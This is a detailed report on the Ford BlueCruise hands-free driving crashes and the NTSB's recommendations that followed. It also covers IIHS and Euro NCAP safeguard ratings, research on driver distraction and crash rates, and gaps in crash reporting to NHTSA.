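The other two concern crash data. The board also repeated an earlier request that NHTSA require new cars to detect alcohol impairment and then prevent or limit driving. Congress had ordered a rule on such technology by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline. This request may be the most relevant to the Philadelphia crash, because a camera that could recognize a phone would still have let a drunk driver use BlueCruise.

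H-26-5 recommends only that Ford improve its warnings, not that it lock out drivers who keep needing them, although Tesla and GM already have lockouts of some kind. The San Antonio driver looked up whenever he was alerted and then went back to the screen, so a penalty for repeated alerts might have influenced him more than another chime.

Ford was also the only carmaker to receive recommendations from this investigation, although the board described the problems as broader challenges for the technology. Other companies that use cameras to monitor hands-free drivers can read the report, but the board did not ask them to check whether a 0.2-second glance resets their timers or whether their cameras can see a phone above the wheel. It relied on the government to set requirements for all carmakers.

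### Ford's response and NHTSA's investigation

On April 14, 2026, NTSB (2026) sent the two recommendations to Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, and asked for a reply within 90 days. Neither the letter nor the crash report records a commitment from Ford to make the changes. During the investigation, Ford cooperated by decrypting data and helping with the phone test. It defended the 65 mph cutoff as a way to avoid false braking and described the limits of emergency braking as common to the industry. Both explanations address why the car did not stop, but not the criticism that such a short glance reset the attention timer.

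Both recommendations apply to new vehicles, so they would also leave existing cars unchanged. Both crashed cars were running BlueCruise 1.0, the version Ford installed at the factory. A recall could cover cars like these. NHTSA opened a defect investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024, after the two crashes. In January 2025 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, covering about 129,000 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. The agency was concerned about how well the system detected stationary vehicles, so a remedy might improve braking without changing the gaze timer.

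When the board published its findings, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, criticized regulators as well as manufacturers. "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology," she said in a statement released by NTSB (2026).

### What Ford adopted from the Autopilot lessons

Ford limited hands-free driving to certain roads, and the limit worked as intended: hands-free BlueCruise would not have been available on the highway at Williston. But both Ford crashes happened on interstates, where a limit based on road type did not help, just as it would not have helped at Culver City or Mountain View. A stricter reading of the 2017 recommendation would have covered speed as well. Ford knew that above 65 mph its cruise control would not respond to stopped vehicles, but it still allowed hands-free driving at 75 mph.

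Ford adopted too weak a form of driver monitoring. Its system rightly tracked the driver's gaze, and it gave its first alert after 5 seconds, while the Tesla at Williston could wait minutes. But the San Antonio driver could restart the warning sequence by glancing at the windshield, much as the Williston driver could by touching the wheel. Both companies accepted a momentary response as evidence of continuous supervision. The NTSB is partly responsible, because its 2017 recommendation was worded loosely enough to allow such a rule.

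In the Ford crashes, as in the Culver City crash, the car met an obstacle it could not handle and the driver had stopped watching for one. The NTSB published its account of the Culver City crash in 2019, two years before Ford launched BlueCruise. Nothing in the record shows whether Ford's engineers studied it. They would have known about the weakness without it, because they had written the 65 mph cutoff themselves. But the Tesla crashes could have taught them how unsafe it is to count on the driver to make up for that weakness.

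## What independent tests found

On March 12, 2024, nine days after the Philadelphia crash, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its first ratings of the safeguards in Level 2 systems. It rated BlueCruise poor overall, although Ford's two systems did better than the other 12 at monitoring the driver. Consumer Reports and Euro NCAP rated Ford more favorably, largely because they measured other things.

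### How IIHS tests the safeguards

IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) describes the test procedure. Testers drive in daylight on straight roads with clear lane lines, at the speed limit or at 45 mph on a track. They run most tests three times and count the worst result.

Testers check driver monitoring mostly by trying to defeat it. They cover the camera with black foil, or drape cheesecloth over a baseball cap so that the driver can see out but the camera can't see the driver's face. The car should prevent the automation from starting, or give a warning within 10 seconds if it is already on. The driver then looks down at the center of the steering wheel, first moving only the eyes and then the whole head, and the car has 15 seconds to detect this. In another test, the driver faces the road but holds up a phone-sized foam block with both hands. If the car monitors the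 driver through the steering wheel, testers repeat this with an ankle weight of up to 5 pounds strapped to the wheel, to see whether the car registers it as a hand.

A system gets a good grade for monitoring if it tracks the driver's eyes, head and hands, an acceptable grade if it tracks two of the three, and a marginal grade if it tracks one. But a system gets no credit for tracking the eyes or head if it can't tell that someone has covered the camera.

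To test the alerts, the driver looks down, holds the block and ignores everything the car does. For a good grade, the car must give two kinds of warning at once, such as a chime and a message, within 10 seconds. By 20 seconds it must add a third kind or begin slowing down. IIHS separately grades what the car does if the driver still doesn't respond. The car should start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive.

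Six more tests check whether the automation works when the driver isn't wearing a seat belt or has switched off automatic emergency braking or the lane-departure system. IIHS also grades automatic lane changes, how the car restarts after stopping in traffic, and whether the driver can nudge the steering wheel without switching off automatic steering.

IIHS combines the grades by adding up demerits. A poor grade for driver monitoring adds 30 demerits. A poor grade on the six safety-feature tests adds 50, which is enough by itself to make the overall rating poor. IIHS gives no demerits to systems that work on unsuitable roads, so it does not score the road limit that the NTSB asked for in 2017.

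### The March 2024 results

One of the 14 systems was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The table's grades come from IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, and the last column totals the demerits for all seven categories, including three not shown.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features | Demerits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
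| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good | 21 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable | 45 |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Good | 46 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | 50 |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro | Poor | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | 65 |
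| Ford hands-required lane centering | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor | 70 |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor | 73 |
| Mercedes-Benz Active Steering Assist | Poor | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | 100 |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor | 110 |
| Lexus Lane Tracing Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal | 120 |
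| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal | Poor | 125 |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | 130 |
| Genesis Lane Following Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | 140 |
| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | 143 |

BlueCruise's rating depended heavily on one category, safety features. With a good grade there, it would have had 23 demerits and an acceptable rating, almost level with Teammate. Ford could probably have achieved this without new hardware. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying some fixes might take "nothing more than a simple software update."

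GM's Super Cruise got a poor grade for driver monitoring, probably because it failed a test with the camera or the driver's face covered and so lost the credit for tracking the eyes and head. Its camera still noticed the driver looking away in time to earn a good grade for attention reminders. The Mercedes-Benz C-Class had no driver-monitoring camera, but it got a higher monitoring grade, marginal, because it could tell when the driver's hands were off the wheel. A driver who isn't trying to cheat the system would presumably get more useful monitoring from Super Cruise.

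The alerts also differed a lot in speed. Teammate gave its first two kinds of warning after 4 seconds and began slowing the car after 16. The Nissan system that requires hands on the wheel started warning at about 6 seconds but missed a good grade because its third kind of warning came at about 21. Seven systems, including Autopilot, had not given two kinds of warning after 15 seconds.

IIHS tested systems from five of the six carmakers that received the NTSB's 2017 letters (all but Volkswagen), and only one, a Nissan system, was rated better than poor. The NTSB had graded the replies from Nissan, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo acceptable. The poor ratings don't prove the letters had no effect, since many of the demerits concern seat belts and emergency braking, which the letters did not mention. But on driver monitoring, the subject of H-17-42, the recipients did no better than the other carmakers,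 and the best grade went to Ford, which did not receive a letter.

Harkey pointed out that every category had at least one system that did well. GM had the best emergency procedures and Ford the best driver monitoring, but no automaker had combined the two. Lexus and Nissan each sold two systems with different grades on the same model, so even within one company, a good safeguard in one system did not always appear in another.

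IIHS expected quick improvement, but in January 2026 it still listed only these 14 systems. The Tesla results also reflect software from before the December 2023 recall.

### Why the same car can rank differently

In January 2023, Consumer Reports ranked BlueCruise first among the systems it had tested, ahead of Super Cruise. The magazine's scores count how well the car steers, how easy the controls are to use, and how well the system keeps the driver engaged. IIHS gives no credit for smooth steering. The NTSB noted that the two organizations had rated some of the same vehicles differently, and took this as a sign that nobody had yet settled what makes a Level 2 system safe.

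Euro NCAP has evaluated these systems since 2018 and graded them since 2020. Its *Assisted Driving gradings* explains that each car gets one score for how well it helps the driver without encouraging overreliance, and another for what it does when something goes wrong. The four regular grades range from Entry to Very Good, and a car can drop to Entry if its assistance is much stronger than its measures to keep the driver engaged.

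IIHS and Euro NCAP rated the C-Class very differently. IIHS gave it 100 demerits, while Euro NCAP graded it Very Good and praised its ability to pull onto the hard shoulder and stop if the driver became unresponsive. IIHS gives no bonus for that maneuver, so it could not offset slow warnings or missing safety interlocks. The cars may also have differed, since IIHS rated the 2022–23 American model and Euro NCAP graded a European one, after tightening its driver-monitoring requirements in 2024.

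Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving 2021* (2021) gives the Mach-E a Good grade, with 69 percent for assistance and 83 percent for safety backup. The tested car had Co-Pilot360, not BlueCruise, so the grade is not evidence about the gaze timer involved in the San Antonio crash.

The testers agreed more about Tesla. In Euro NCAP's first rankings of assisted driving systems, Ford's Kuga scored more than twice as many points as the Tesla Model 3 for keeping the driver engaged, according to the enthusiast site Ford Authority (*Ford Kuga Tops First-Ever Euro NCAP Rankings For Assisted Driving Systems*, 2020).

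### What the tests missed in BlueCruise

IIHS tests attention with one unbroken look away from the road. BlueCruise handles that well, because it gives both a message and a chime within 5 to 8 seconds and IIHS allows 10. The San Antonio driver kept looking up for a fraction of a second, which restarted the timer. The IIHS tests don't include repeated brief glances like these or a stopped vehicle.

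IIHS found a fault related to the Philadelphia crash. Ford's systems did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with the foam block. But the tester keeps looking at the road during this test, so the test does not show whether the camera would register a look at a phone as a look at the road. The NTSB answered that question eight months later, using a real phone.

IIHS also penalized Ford over the safety features. It did not publish which of the six tests BlueCruise failed, but the NTSB found that drivers could switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, which would fail at least one of them. The test criteria had been public for about two years when the NTSB asked Ford to keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise use.

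### Euro NCAP's attention rules applied to San Antonio

Under Euro NCAP's rules, as summarized by the NTSB, a car must warn the driver after a single look away from the road of more than 3 seconds, or after shorter looks away that add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds.

Euro NCAP's own documents are looser. *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) lets the carmaker set the limit for a single look between 3 and 4 seconds, and accepts other ways of detecting repeated glances. It describes the reset as a look long enough to interpret the road fully. Under *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the carmaker declares its own reset time and the laboratory tests against it, so the 2-second figure relies on the NTSB's account. Meeting these conditions earns points in a voluntary rating, and a carmaker can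 sell a car without meeting them.

The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the 10-second limit, as long as nothing reset the count. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the impact, adding the 4 seconds the camera recorded at the end to 5 to 8 seconds for each of the two looks that had set off alerts. That may be a little high. The first alert came 29 seconds before the impact, and the look that triggered it must have begun at least 5 seconds earlier, so most of that look fell outside the 30-second window. Counting only the part inside the window gives about 10 to 13 seconds, plus any glances the car did not record.

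It is harder to tell whether the rules would have helped him:

- **The 3-second rule** would have interrupted his second long look 2 to 5 seconds before Ford's alert did. It would not have applied in the last 5 seconds, because none of his three glances at the screen lasted that long.
- **The 10-second rule** could have produced a warning in those last 5 seconds, but only if he had not looked at the road for 2 seconds at a stretch beforehand. The camera data do not cover the 3 seconds between his second alert and the start of the recording. If he spent 2 of them watching the road, the count would have started again from zero and reached only 4 by the time of the impact.

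Ford's second alert came about 880 feet before the Honda, which was already in view. The driver looked up but did not brake. An earlier or more persistent warning would have given him more chances to see the car, but he had already missed one when he looked up.

Euro NCAP also gives points for a remedy that relies less on the driver. *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (Euro NCAP, 2025) requires the collision warning or emergency braking to react at least 0.2 seconds sooner when the driver is looking away. After short glances, the system must keep this earlier timing until the driver has watched the road for a full second, which the San Antonio driver never did in the last 5 seconds. But at his speed, a car travels only about 22 feet in 0.2 seconds, and the earlier timing would not have helped if the sensors never detected the Honda.

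The European rules also have gaps. Cars earn credit for noticing a phone held at the upper left or right of the steering wheel, but the rules exclude the central area straight ahead of the driver, where the Philadelphia driver may have held hers. The rules also let some cars stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. Palao, in a paper explaining the definitions, wrote that the link to crash risk is best understood for a single long glance, so the 10-second total looks more like a reasonable judgment than a measured threshold for danger.

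### The European Union and United Nations rules

The EU now requires some of this monitoring. Gaze-based distraction warnings have been mandatory in new models since 2024 and in every new car since July 2026. The requirement applies whether the driver or the automation is steering, so it also covers cars without Level 2 systems, whose drivers can be just as distracted.

A separate United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems, No. 171, covers Level 2 systems directly and took effect in September 2024. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate its warnings if not. In countries that apply it, an approval authority has to accept the system before the carmaker can sell it. This approval is close to the outside check the NTSB wanted from NHTSA in 2017, but the United States does not use the UN's approval system. Carmakers can also get more capable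 systems approved under the regulation, as BMW did when it extended hands-free driving to highway interchanges.

### Redesigns that followed a rating or a rule

A test or rule can help companies learn from each other's crashes even if their engineers never read a crash report, because every company has to meet the same requirement. Some evidence suggests that the crashes influenced the testers. Carmudi's *Euro NCAP publishes Assisted Driving ratings of 7 Highway Assist-equipped cars* reproduces a 2021 statement that defended the tests of driver engagement and cited "Reports from America" about drivers who expected too much of their cars. IIHS also referred to high-profile crashes when it published its ratings.

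Carmakers that changed a Level 2 system because of a rating are much harder to find. The closest case is the Polestar 2, which got a Moderate grade from Euro NCAP in November 2021. Euro NCAP's *Auto-Off* (2021), which announced the grade, also said that Polestar would soon update the car's software and that Euro NCAP looked forward to assessing it again. But the car had lost points for the quality of its assistance, so the update was probably meant to improve how it drove rather than how closely it monitored the driver.

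The carmakers made no firm promises in reply to the IIHS ratings either. In Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024), Nissan said it was evaluating the results, Toyota said it considers outside tests when it works on safety, and GM said Super Cruise was meant to improve the driving experience and was not a safety feature. IIHS reported that some manufacturers were already changing their software, but it did not name the changes or attribute them to the new tests. It had published its main criteria in January 2022 and expected to release the first ratings that year (IIHS, 2022). Carmakers therefore had two years' notice, although that may have been too short to add a camera to a car already in production.

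Ratings do change cars in other areas. BMW and Ford modified the headlights on the X3 and Explorer, and both vehicles then qualified for IIHS's highest award (Claims Journal, *IIHS*, 2025). Seat-belt reminders also improved across the industry. Only 16 percent of 2022 models earned a good rating for them, the year IIHS began testing, compared with nearly three-quarters of the 2025 models it evaluated (Zino, *IIHS Safety Award to Use Risky Driver Behavior Tech*, 2025). IIHS credits its ratings with speeding up this improvement. It has an interest in that explanation, but the size and timing of the change make it plausible.

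Carmakers probably changed their headlights so readily because headlights count toward the Top Safety Pick award, which they advertise. Level 2 safeguards still weren't among the award requirements that IIHS (2026) listed in May. FenderBender's *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety adds vehicle technology to Top Safety Pick* reported that IIHS plans to add driver attention systems in the coming years. Euro NCAP already has a rule, in force since January 2026, that a car offering assisted driving gets no driver-monitoring points toward its main safety rating unless it scores at least 50 percent on both driver monitoring and cooperation with the driver in the separate assisted-driving test.

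The clearest change to a Level 2 system came from a binding UN limit on hands-off driving, which Tesla followed in Europe but not in the United States.

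## What drivers do, how often they crash and what companies find out

A track test measures how a car responds when a trained tester looks away on cue. Whether the safeguards work on the road depends on how ordinary drivers behave after weeks with a system, and on whether they crash less often than they would have without it. Researchers have studied both, mostly in cars without a driver-facing camera or a map-based limit on where the system works. Carmakers can also learn from crashes in their own cars if they hear about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month.

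### Attention over a month of use

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab ran the most detailed of these studies. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent two 2017 Volvo S90 sedans in turn to 29 Boston-area drivers for four weeks each and filmed them at the wheel. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Volvo Level 2 system that worked on any type of road. It required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and checked for this by measuring steering-wheel torque.

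Analysts reviewed the video of highway driving above 25 mph and marked every moment when the driver was handling a phone, using the car's screen or buttons, eating, grooming, reaching for something or reading. During the project, Volvo dealers installed two software updates that the researchers had not asked for, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B between them and group C after both. The table shows the share of driving time that each group spent on these activities.

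| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later became more distracted with it. We would expect this pattern from automation complacency, but the last column is a reason for caution, because the later figures for these two groups come from about an hour and a half of Pilot Assist driving in total, shared among 20 people.

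Group C provides most of the evidence. From the start, its drivers were distracted for about a third of the time with Pilot Assist, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually. The gap was statistically significant in the first two weeks but not in the last two. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) applied the 30 percent figure to all 29 volunteers, but the figure describes only the nine in Group C.

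It is unclear why group C behaved differently. Its drivers spent more than twice as long on highways as either of the other groups, and their training had emphasized the benefits of the automation. The first update had also made the automatic steering cut out less often. In the published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggested that a lot of driving in conditions where the system performs well may have brought on the distraction sooner.

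The group C figures also support the NTSB's objection to judging attention by whether a driver's hands are on the wheel. With Pilot Assist on, these drivers had both hands off the wheel for 2 percent of the time or less. A sensor that detected every such moment would therefore have missed most of the distraction, although some of the activities, such as drinking coffee, need not take the eyes off the road for long. The second update had made Volvo's hands-off warning more insistent, with a red symbol and pulsing tones. Group C, the only group to drive with this warning, was still the most distracted.

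The ten drivers in an earlier paper from the project, published in 2021, were group A, so the later study extends that paper and only groups B and C count as new evidence. The 2021 paper is sometimes treated as a separate finding. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* quoted Reagan as saying that some drivers may be getting "lulled into a false sense of security."

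A second month-long study looked at how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to warnings in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. They drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. The Star reported that they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly kept the warnings from escalating. IIHS said many drivers soon learned the interval between reminders. Its president, David Harkey, argued that the system had trained people to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds."

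The number of warnings is a poor measure of how distracted these drivers were, because a torque sensor can also warn an attentive driver with a light grip. The drivers also learned to answer warnings before they escalated, which is more informative. The driver at Williston had done the same, but with only one driver it was hard to tell whether this was a personal habit. The Tesla study suggests that many people learn to do it within a month.

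### Crash rates with and without Level 2

More distraction does not necessarily mean more crashes. Drivers may wait for easy stretches of road to use their phones or eat, and the automation may prevent some of the mistakes people make when they steer.

The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, first looked for an effect in insurance claims. Nissans and BMWs with automatic emergency braking had fewer claims for damage to other people's property, but adding Level 2 brought no further reduction. IIHS acknowledged a serious weakness in these data, which don't show whether the automation was on or what kind of road the crash happened on. A benefit on highways could easily go unnoticed among thousands of low-speed collisions.

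Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, looked for such a benefit in police reports from 17 states. She counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes on limited-access roads, the crashes Level 2 has the best chance of preventing. The sample was Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017. She identified the cars with Level 2 by their vehicle identification numbers, estimated mileage from odometer readings, and adjusted for the state, the model year and the driver's age and gender.

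The BMWs showed no clear benefit from Level 2. Cars with it had 11 percent fewer lane-departure crashes per mile than cars with only lane-departure prevention, which steers briefly when the car drifts, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Nissan Rogues with Level 2 crashed less often than those without it, but the automation probably wasn't the reason. On highways, they had 26 percent fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with only emergency braking, and 25 percent fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with only lane-departure prevention. Both results were borderline statistically significant. Cicchino then ran the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use Level 2 and it mostly doesn't work unless the car is following another vehicle. If the automation were responsible for the lower rates, the difference should have shrunk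 or vanished there. Instead, it grew to 43 percent for rear-end crashes and 31 percent for lane-departure crashes.

Something else about these cars or their owners therefore probably contributed. Better headlights may be one reason, because the difference in lane departures on highways was larger in the dark. Owners who paid for the optional system may also have driven differently. When the NTSB cited this study, it said Level 2 had not resulted in lower crash rates, which is fair for the BMWs but a little too simple for the Nissans.

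The study doesn't rule out a benefit either. Cicchino could not separate the odometer readings by type of road. If owners with Level 2 did more of their driving on highways, they would have had fewer crashes on slow roads because they spent less time there, and the study would have understated the benefit on highways. The method could still detect a large effect, since emergency braking alone was associated with about half as many rear-end crashes.

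Any effect of Level 2 on total crashes would be small, because only 6 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates. Interstates carried 26 percent of all miles driven but had only 10 percent of the crashes, so a company can make its automation look safe by comparing its crash rate, which comes mostly from highway miles, with the rate for all driving. Goodall (2024), whose work Cicchino summarizes, adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the share of freeway driving and found that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

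### Why nobody has isolated the safeguards

These studies describe the problem that the NTSB wanted carmakers to fix, but they can't show whether a camera or a map limit helps. The Volvo, Nissan and BMW systems had neither, and the Tesla study had no comparison group with a different kind of monitoring.

GM's Super Cruise has had both safeguards since 2017, and Cicchino summarizes two studies of it. Leslie and colleagues (2022) compared GM vehicles with and without Super Cruise on limited-access highways and found no meaningful difference in the risk of rear-end and lane-departure crashes. LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) followed Cadillac drivers and found that hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions.

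Both studies evaluated the system as a whole. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may make them less ready to react, but it also watches them with a camera, which may make them more ready. If those two effects canceled out, the crash rates would match what Leslie and colleagues found. A comparison with cars that have no Level 2 system cannot show whether that happened or the camera simply had no effect.

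LeBlanc and colleagues found that owners never turned on Super Cruise in 28 percent of the vehicles that had it. In nearly half of the others, owners used it for less than a tenth of their miles on eligible roads. A study that classifies cars by their equipment counts all of these as Super Cruise cars, which would hide much of any effect the system has, good or bad.

A newer project, described in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of drowsy distracted driving while using partial driving automation*, plans to analyze recordings of more than 230 drivers of Level 2 cars, comparing periods when the system is on with periods when it is available but off. It will also examine whether drivers turn the automation on because they are about to do something distracting or are getting drowsy. This matters for interpreting the Volvo results, because if a driver turns on Pilot Assist in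 order to answer a message, the distraction isn't simply an effect of the automation. The project may answer only part of the question, since it compares driving with automation to driving without it.

To isolate the camera's effect, researchers would have to vary the monitoring and keep the rest of the car the same. A carmaker is in the best position to do this. It could send a stricter gaze timer to a random half of its cars in a software update, then compare how long drivers in each group look away and how often they brake hard. A map limit would be harder to test this way because the drivers without it would have to use the automation on roads it was not designed for. There appears to be no published study of either kind.

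### Tesla's 2,439 reports and Ford's 35

In July 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 began requiring companies to report crashes involving driving automation. When the Ford crashes happened, a company had to report a crash if a Level 2 system had been in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives.

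From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, according to the NTSB. One other automaker reported 99, another reported 60, and nine reported fewer than ten each. Ford submitted 35, though NHTSA's website showed 31, probably because the agency decided that some did not meet the criteria.

Tesla's crash count is about 70 times Ford's, but this is very weak evidence of which company's cars crash more often, because the counts depend heavily on how each company finds out about crashes. Telematics, the data a car automatically sends to its manufacturer, was the source for 83 percent of Tesla's reports. Other companies mostly have to wait for someone to tell them about a crash.

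The published percentages suggest that, without the reports that came from telematics, Tesla would have roughly 415 reports and all the other companies together about 330. Tesla's share would then fall from 85 percent to around 55. Tesla would have heard about some of those crashes anyway, from drivers, lawyers or the news, so its share under equal conditions would presumably be between 55 and 85 percent.

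Calculating a crash rate also takes a measure of use, such as the number of miles driven with the system on, which the order does not require companies to report. Tesla's Autopilot works on many kinds of road, and its drivers may use it more than other drivers use similar systems. Tesla could therefore have more crashes to report even if Autopilot were no more dangerous per mile.

The other companies have many Level 2 cars on the road. The industry study, which did not include Tesla, found lane centering in 54 percent of 2023 models from manufacturers that account for 80 percent of the US passenger fleet. With that many cars, it is hard to believe that a large manufacturer had fewer than ten reportable crashes in four and a half years, even if many owners rarely use the system. The NTSB concluded that companies were probably underreporting. They may not be hiding crashes, since the order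 only requires a company to report what it knows.

Until June 16, 2025, NHTSA gave companies one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and five days for the rest. Since then, they have had five days for all of them, the NTSB says. The change probably matters less than a rule NHTSA kept, which counts the days from when the company learns of the crash. A company that hears about a death a month later can still report it on time.

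### How Ford heard about its own crashes

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. The Philadelphia crash occurred eight days after the one in San Antonio, before Ford knew about the first. No carmaker could have redesigned its driver monitoring in eight days, but the delay shows how little Ford knew about what was happening in its cars.

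In Philadelphia, the driver told police at the scene that her car had been in "auto drive" mode. The car had also called 911 automatically through Ford's 911 Assist. It sent crash data to Ford, but Ford had not designed the system to report whether BlueCruise was on. Ford learned of the crash only about a month later, when the NTSB asked for details after the police had failed to obtain information about the system.

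Ford told the NTSB that it looks for reportable crashes in its insurance service program, complaints to NHTSA, telematics, the news and social media. The insurance program supplies at least 92 percent of the incidents Ford initially considers, and most of these turn out not to involve BlueCruise. The table shows how Ford learned of the 35 incidents it reported.

| Source | July 2021–May 2024 | June 2024–December 2025 |
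|---|---|---|
| Driver or driver's representative | 7 | 9 |
| Complaint to NHTSA | 1 | 1 |
| Telematics | 1 | 1 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 | 0 |
| Ford's social media search | 1 | 0 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 0 | 1 |
| Ford's own test driving | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 18 |

Even the two telematics entries overstate what Ford's cars reported. The first involved a pickup truck in which Ford was testing an experimental system. In the second, the driver reported the crash, according to the entry's description. It may be that no ordinary customer's Ford alerted the company to a Level 2 crash, although the 11 unknown sources could include one that did.

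Ford's cars already had hardware that sent the company data about BlueCruise, but the data did not include whether an airbag had deployed, the most obvious sign of a serious crash. The NTSB thought that adding this, along with whether Level 2 was on, would make identifying reportable crashes much more reliable. Ford had built its telematics for other purposes and had not adapted them after the order took effect.

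Even after Ford learned of the crashes, the cars' records of them had gaps. The main BlueCruise computer recorded nothing in the San Antonio crash. Ford suggested that the crash had cut the computer's power, but police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and investigators never found out why it had recorded nothing. One of Ford's data programs continuously sends information about BlueCruise, but it missed the last five and a half minutes of the San Antonio trip and all of the Philadelphia trip. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on.

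### The requests for standard crash data

The NTSB had seen this problem coming. On September 28, 2017, the day it wrote to the six carmakers about Williston, it also sent the federal government three requests about data:

- **H-17-37** asked the Department of Transportation to define what data investigators need to understand how automation was involved in a crash.
- **H-17-39** asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new cars, so that they would record the data and investigators could easily get it.
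- **H-17-40** asked NHTSA to set a standard reporting format and make manufacturers report incidents, crashes and the miles driven with the automation on.

The NTSB repeated all three recommendations in March 2020, after the Mountain View investigation, and rated the government's response unacceptable that year. The Standing General Order later met part of H-17-40 by requiring crash reports, but it did not require cars to record anything. A company can therefore comply fully without reporting whether the driver received a warning if the car did not store that information.

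NHTSA had a chance to close this gap when it revised its rule on event data recorders, the devices that save a car's speed, braking and similar measurements around a crash. NHTSA estimated that 99.5 percent of model-year 2021 passenger vehicles had one. In December 2024, the agency lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from 2 measurements a second to 10. It added nothing about automation, although the NTSB had urged it to. That autumn, NHTSA also listed a separate proposal that would have covered partial automation, but dropped it in 2025.

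The European Union has gone further by requiring recorders to store the status of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before a crash. The requirement has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new passenger cars since July 2024. It covers adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, the two main parts of Level 2, though the rules don't mention Level 2 by name. A carmaker that sells in both markets already has to build such recorders for Europe.

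In March 2026, the NTSB closed the three old requests as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and sent NHTSA two narrower ones, which it set out in a letter on April 14. H-26-2 asks NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to automatically notify the manufacturer of any crash that the Standing General Order covers. H-26-3 asks it to require event data recorders to store, at a minimum, whether the system was available and engaged, whether it failed to start, what alerts the driver received and whether any part had a fault. Neither was on the NHTSA list of open recommendations in June.

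H-26-2 would fix the problem that kept Ford from finding out about crashes, and it should be fairly easy to carry out. Sixteen automakers already offer automatic crash notification in the United States on at least some 2024 models, and the EU has required it since 2018.

Neither of the new requests, however, asks for the miles driven with the automation on, which H-17-40 did. If NHTSA adopted both, the counts would become more complete, but nobody outside the companies could turn them into crash rates. The minimum list in H-26-3 also covers alerts but not where the driver was looking. In San Antonio, a record of alerts would have shown a warning 8 seconds before the impact and then no more alerts, which could suggest that the driver was watching the road. Investigators could tell otherwise only because Ford had chosen to store the driver's glances from its camera system.

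### Learning from a company's own crashes or a rival's

By May 2024, Ford had reported only 15 Level 2 incidents apart from the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, and one of those involved the experimental truck. That is too few to reveal a pattern of drivers looking up just long enough to reset the attention timer. The most common known source of the reports was also drivers, who can describe their own attention only roughly. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he had often glanced at the screen for directions, but only the camera data showed how briefly he had looked up between glances.

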